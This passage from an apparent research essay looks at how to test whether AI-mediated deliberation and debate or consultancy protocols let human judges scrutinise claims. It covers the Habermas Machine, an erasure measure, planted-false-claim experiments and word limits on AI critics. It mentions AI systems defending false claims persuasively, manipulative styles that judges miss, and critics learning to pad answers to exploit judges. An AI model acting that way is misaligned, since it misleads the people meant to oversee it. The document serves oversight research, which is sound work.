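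According to Zaghouani, these critics agree that endorsement is not enough. People must also be able to find out how the system used what they wrote, challenge it and change the result. Someone might endorse a statement because it is pleasant and vague, without noticing that it leaves out their main objection.

Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They pointed out that people need some agreement to act together, and that a group statement can describe several opinions instead of merging them into one. Someone may endorse such a statement as a fair account of a remaining disagreement. In that case, high endorsement would not mean that the system had silenced anyone.

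They also tested whether people's criticisms had any effect. People preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time, but perhaps only because they had put effort into improving it. In a further experiment with 245 people, everyone wrote criticisms, but the system ignored those criticisms when writing some of the revised statements. People ranked the statements that used their criticisms above those that did not, and differences in length did not explain this, so the criticisms did have an effect.

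*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the system, reports that participants usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt pressure to adopt a particular view. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment in which the system ignored some criticisms, because people can feel they have influenced a result when they have not.

The Habermas Machine also does not check facts, which is a bigger gap. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. They ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, but left out the expert testimony that such assemblies normally include. If everyone in a group shares a false belief, nobody will object to it, and the system has no step for identifying it as false.

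The six decisions in the pesticide example show where this design is open and where it is closed. Participants can criticise a statement and give it a low rating. But they do not choose the question, ask each other questions or hear from an outside critic, and the process always produces a winning statement. The system's training also rewards agreement. This does not make the statements unfair, but it makes a high endorsement rate weak evidence that a factual claim in a statement is true.

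The later essay also concedes that a system designed to win endorsement from a very large group might produce short, bland statements. It suggests showing people how the system predicted they would vote, so they can correct mistakes. It also suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground within each group, then combining the groups in stages. Residents could read the statement from each stage and see where an objection had disappeared.

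### Making a result contestable

A result is contestable if the people it affects can challenge it and have a real chance of changing it. Zaghouani proposes several ways to achieve this in group discussions:

- The system links each clause of a statement to the contributions it probably came from. To check a link, it writes the statement again without one contribution and sees whether the clause changes.
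- Each statement includes a line naming a conflict that remains unresolved.
- People can challenge clauses that misrepresent them, up to three times per round. People whose views are under-represented can make more challenges.
- No statement becomes final until people have approved it, and they can veto it.

Zaghouani also proposes a measure of erasure, which estimates how much important criticism a statement leaves out:

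erasure = Σ *s*(*x*) × (1 − *m*(*x*))

Here *s*(*x*) is the importance of criticism *x*, and *m*(*x*) is its similarity in meaning to the closest clause in the statement, which a language model measures. Suppose one criticism has importance 2 and similarity 0.4, and another has importance 1 and similarity 0.9. The erasure score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.3, and almost all of it comes from the first criticism.

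Zaghouani proposes these designs for future systems and has not yet tested them. A statement can also get a good erasure score by repeating a criticism without answering it. For example, "Some people worried about bees, but most were satisfied" would score well because it is similar in meaning to an objection about bees. The measure may help find missing objections, but a person still has to check how the statement treats the ones it includes.

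The same ideas could help a judge check a factual claim. If an AI system's report on the pesticide linked each conclusion to a trial, the judge could challenge one link without rejecting the whole report. The challenge would need to go to someone other than that system, because the system could respond with a more persuasive version of the same conclusion.

### Four tests

The following tests rely on what judges do, because asking them whether a protocol was fair is not enough. Most participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment failed to identify which side had used a manipulative style, and missing evidence may be even harder to notice. Researchers have already used some of these tests, while others are proposals.

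An experimenter can test whether a design closes down scrutiny by having the system defend a mixture of true and false claims, without telling the judges which are which. If judges accept 85% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones, they have little real ability to reject a claim under that protocol.

This test is well established. Michael and colleagues had consultants defend the wrong answer half the time, and other researchers have hidden errors in summaries and code. The false claims need to be defended as well as the true ones, though. Otherwise judges may reject them only because the defence is poor, as may have happened when GPT-4's defences of false claims were clumsy. An experimenter could check this by asking people who know the subject to rate the quality of each defence before using it.

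**Restore one missing channel.** Planted claims can show that judges fail to reject falsehoods, but not which part of the design is responsible. To find out, the experimenter can give judges one thing that the design withheld, such as the source, a critic or more turns:

1. Judges go through the protocol as designed and give their verdicts.
2. The experimenter randomly divides the accepted claims into two groups.
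3. For one group, judges receive the missing item. For the other, they spend the same amount of time reviewing what they have already seen.
4. All the judges give a second verdict.
5. The experimenter counts how many acceptances judges withdrew in each group.

A designer who restores one item at a time can tell which one mattered. If judges withdraw many acceptances after reading the trial reports but few after an extra round of questions, the designer should look first at access to evidence.

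Two experiments have come close to this procedure. McAleese and colleagues had "flawless" answers reviewed a second time, with and without a critic's report. Tessler and colleagues compared statements that used people's criticisms with statements that ignored them. The full procedure, with access to the source, is still only a proposal.

One way to tell whether a design closes down scrutiny is to list every objection in a transcript and record whether the other side answered, conceded or ignored it. Michael and colleagues did something similar for the debates that judges got wrong, and found that in 21% of them a debater had failed to respond to the other side's arguments.

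That figure alone does not show that ignored arguments cause mistakes, because debaters may have ignored arguments just as often when the judge was right. One proposal is to log correct verdicts as well. Another is to log objections that nobody had a chance to make under the protocol. Each judge could privately write down any doubts before giving a verdict, even in a design that allows no questions. If 40 of 100 judges wrote down a doubt about bees and the system never mentioned bees, the design would have a gap that an ordinary transcript could not show.

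Before judges give a verdict, experimenters can ask what would change their minds by having them complete a sentence such as "I would reject this claim if …". One judge might write "if a trial found that bees died near treated fields". An experimenter who knows of such a trial can then show it to the judge and see whether the verdict changes.

One test is to ask judges, before they decide, what evidence would make them reject the claim. If they can't name any, they may not have understood what the claim depends on. If they name evidence they couldn't have found under the protocol, they have identified a point where the design closes down scrutiny. If they see the evidence they named and still accept the claim, they may be relying on something else, such as the system's confident tone. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges could tell the debaters what they needed to prove, which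 is part of this test. The other part, comparing judges' answers with their later verdicts, is a proposal.

People are not always good at predicting what would persuade them, so a mismatch in one case proves little. Someone might also reasonably keep a verdict after learning about the bees if a later trial had found a different cause of death. The test is more informative when many judges ignore evidence they said would matter.

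### Counting changed verdicts

Suppose judges accept 240 claims after a consultancy, and the experimenter randomly splits these into two groups of 120. The judges then judge all the claims again, but they may read the sources for only one group. The other group is the control.

With the sources, judges withdraw 36 of 120 acceptances, or 30%. Without them, they withdraw 8 of 120, or about 7%. The excess is:

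36/120 − 8/120 = 28/120 ≈ 23 percentage points

The control group is needed because people sometimes change their minds just because someone asks them again. Without it, the experimenter would wrongly attribute all 36 withdrawals to the sources. With groups of this size and a different judge for each claim, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way, so the excess is very unlikely to be due to chance.

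The excess shows that access to the sources affected verdicts, but not whether it improved them. For that, the experimenter needs to know which claims were true. Suppose each group contained 80 true claims and 40 false ones:

| | With sources | Control |
|---|---|---|
| False claims withdrawn, out of 40 | 27 | 4 |
| True claims withdrawn, out of 80 | 9 | 4 |
| All claims withdrawn, out of 120 | 36 | 8 |
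| Right in the end, out of 120 | 98 | 80 |

The last row counts the false claims that judges withdrew and the true claims they still accepted. Judges who had the sources withdrew 23 more false claims than the control group and only 5 more true ones. The original design had kept judges from seeing information that would have helped them.

Suppose instead that the 36 withdrawals were of 9 false claims and 27 true ones. The excess would still be 23 points, but judges would be right about only 62 of the 120 claims, compared with 80 in the control group. The sources might be so technical that judges mistook harmless details for problems. In that case, withholding the sources had protected judges from these mistakes, and the designer should look for a clearer way to present the evidence before giving them access.

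The experimenter should also ask judges to reconsider claims they rejected. A design can hide evidence for a true claim as easily as evidence against a false one, and an experimenter who counts only withdrawn acceptances would miss the true claims that judges rejected because the evidence was hidden.

A small excess does not prove that a design is open, because judges may not have opened the sources or may have been reluctant to admit a mistake. The experimenter can check for both by recording what judges read and by giving some new judges the sources from the beginning. If the new judges reject far more false claims than the original judges did after reading the same sources, the original judges' first verdicts were probably hard to change.

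A large excess would be unsurprising in some experiments. Michael and colleagues deliberately hid the story from judges, so judges who then read it would presumably correct many of their mistakes. Comparing debate with consultancy would be more useful. If reading the story changed fewer verdicts after debate than after consultancy, this would suggest that the opponent had already pointed out much of what judges needed to know.

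### When a limit protects the judge

To help the judge, some designs restrict what people can say. Kenton and colleagues, for example, limited critics to 150 words so that they could not win by length alone. Critics lost more of their reward the further they went over the limit.

This restriction may leave a critic without room for a full explanation. For example, a solution might contain a false step that takes one line to write but a page to refute. Kenton and colleagues hoped to find a less restrictive way to keep critics from exploiting the judge.

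A word limit therefore both closes down scrutiny and protects it. The rule alone doesn't show which effect is larger, but the method for counting changed verdicts can help. An experimenter could raise the limit from 150 words to 300 for a random half of the solutions. If the longer criticisms mostly led judges to reject wrong solutions that they would otherwise have accepted, the original limit was too strict, but if they mostly led judges to reject correct solutions, it was protecting judges from being misled.

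The answer might change during training. Critics that have learned to write 150 useful words may at first use 300 words well, then later learn that padding helps them win. A developer who tested the higher limit before training critics under it could wrongly conclude that it was harmless. The test is more reliable if the developer trains critics under each limit and repeats the test as training continues.

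A designer might also keep criticisms short but let the judge ask for more detail on any point. The critic could not overwhelm the judge with a long first message, but could still explain a subtle objection if asked. This might work less well for judges who don't realise that a short objection deserves a follow-up question.

Time and money also limit how much a judge can examine. Stirling and colleagues accepted that these limits can justify a narrower assessment, as long as nobody defends the decision by claiming that the process was perfectly objective. A regulator with one day to judge the pesticide may reasonably have read only a summary. The regulator should state in the decision that they did not read the trial reports, so that anyone who later has reason to doubt the summary knows to check them.
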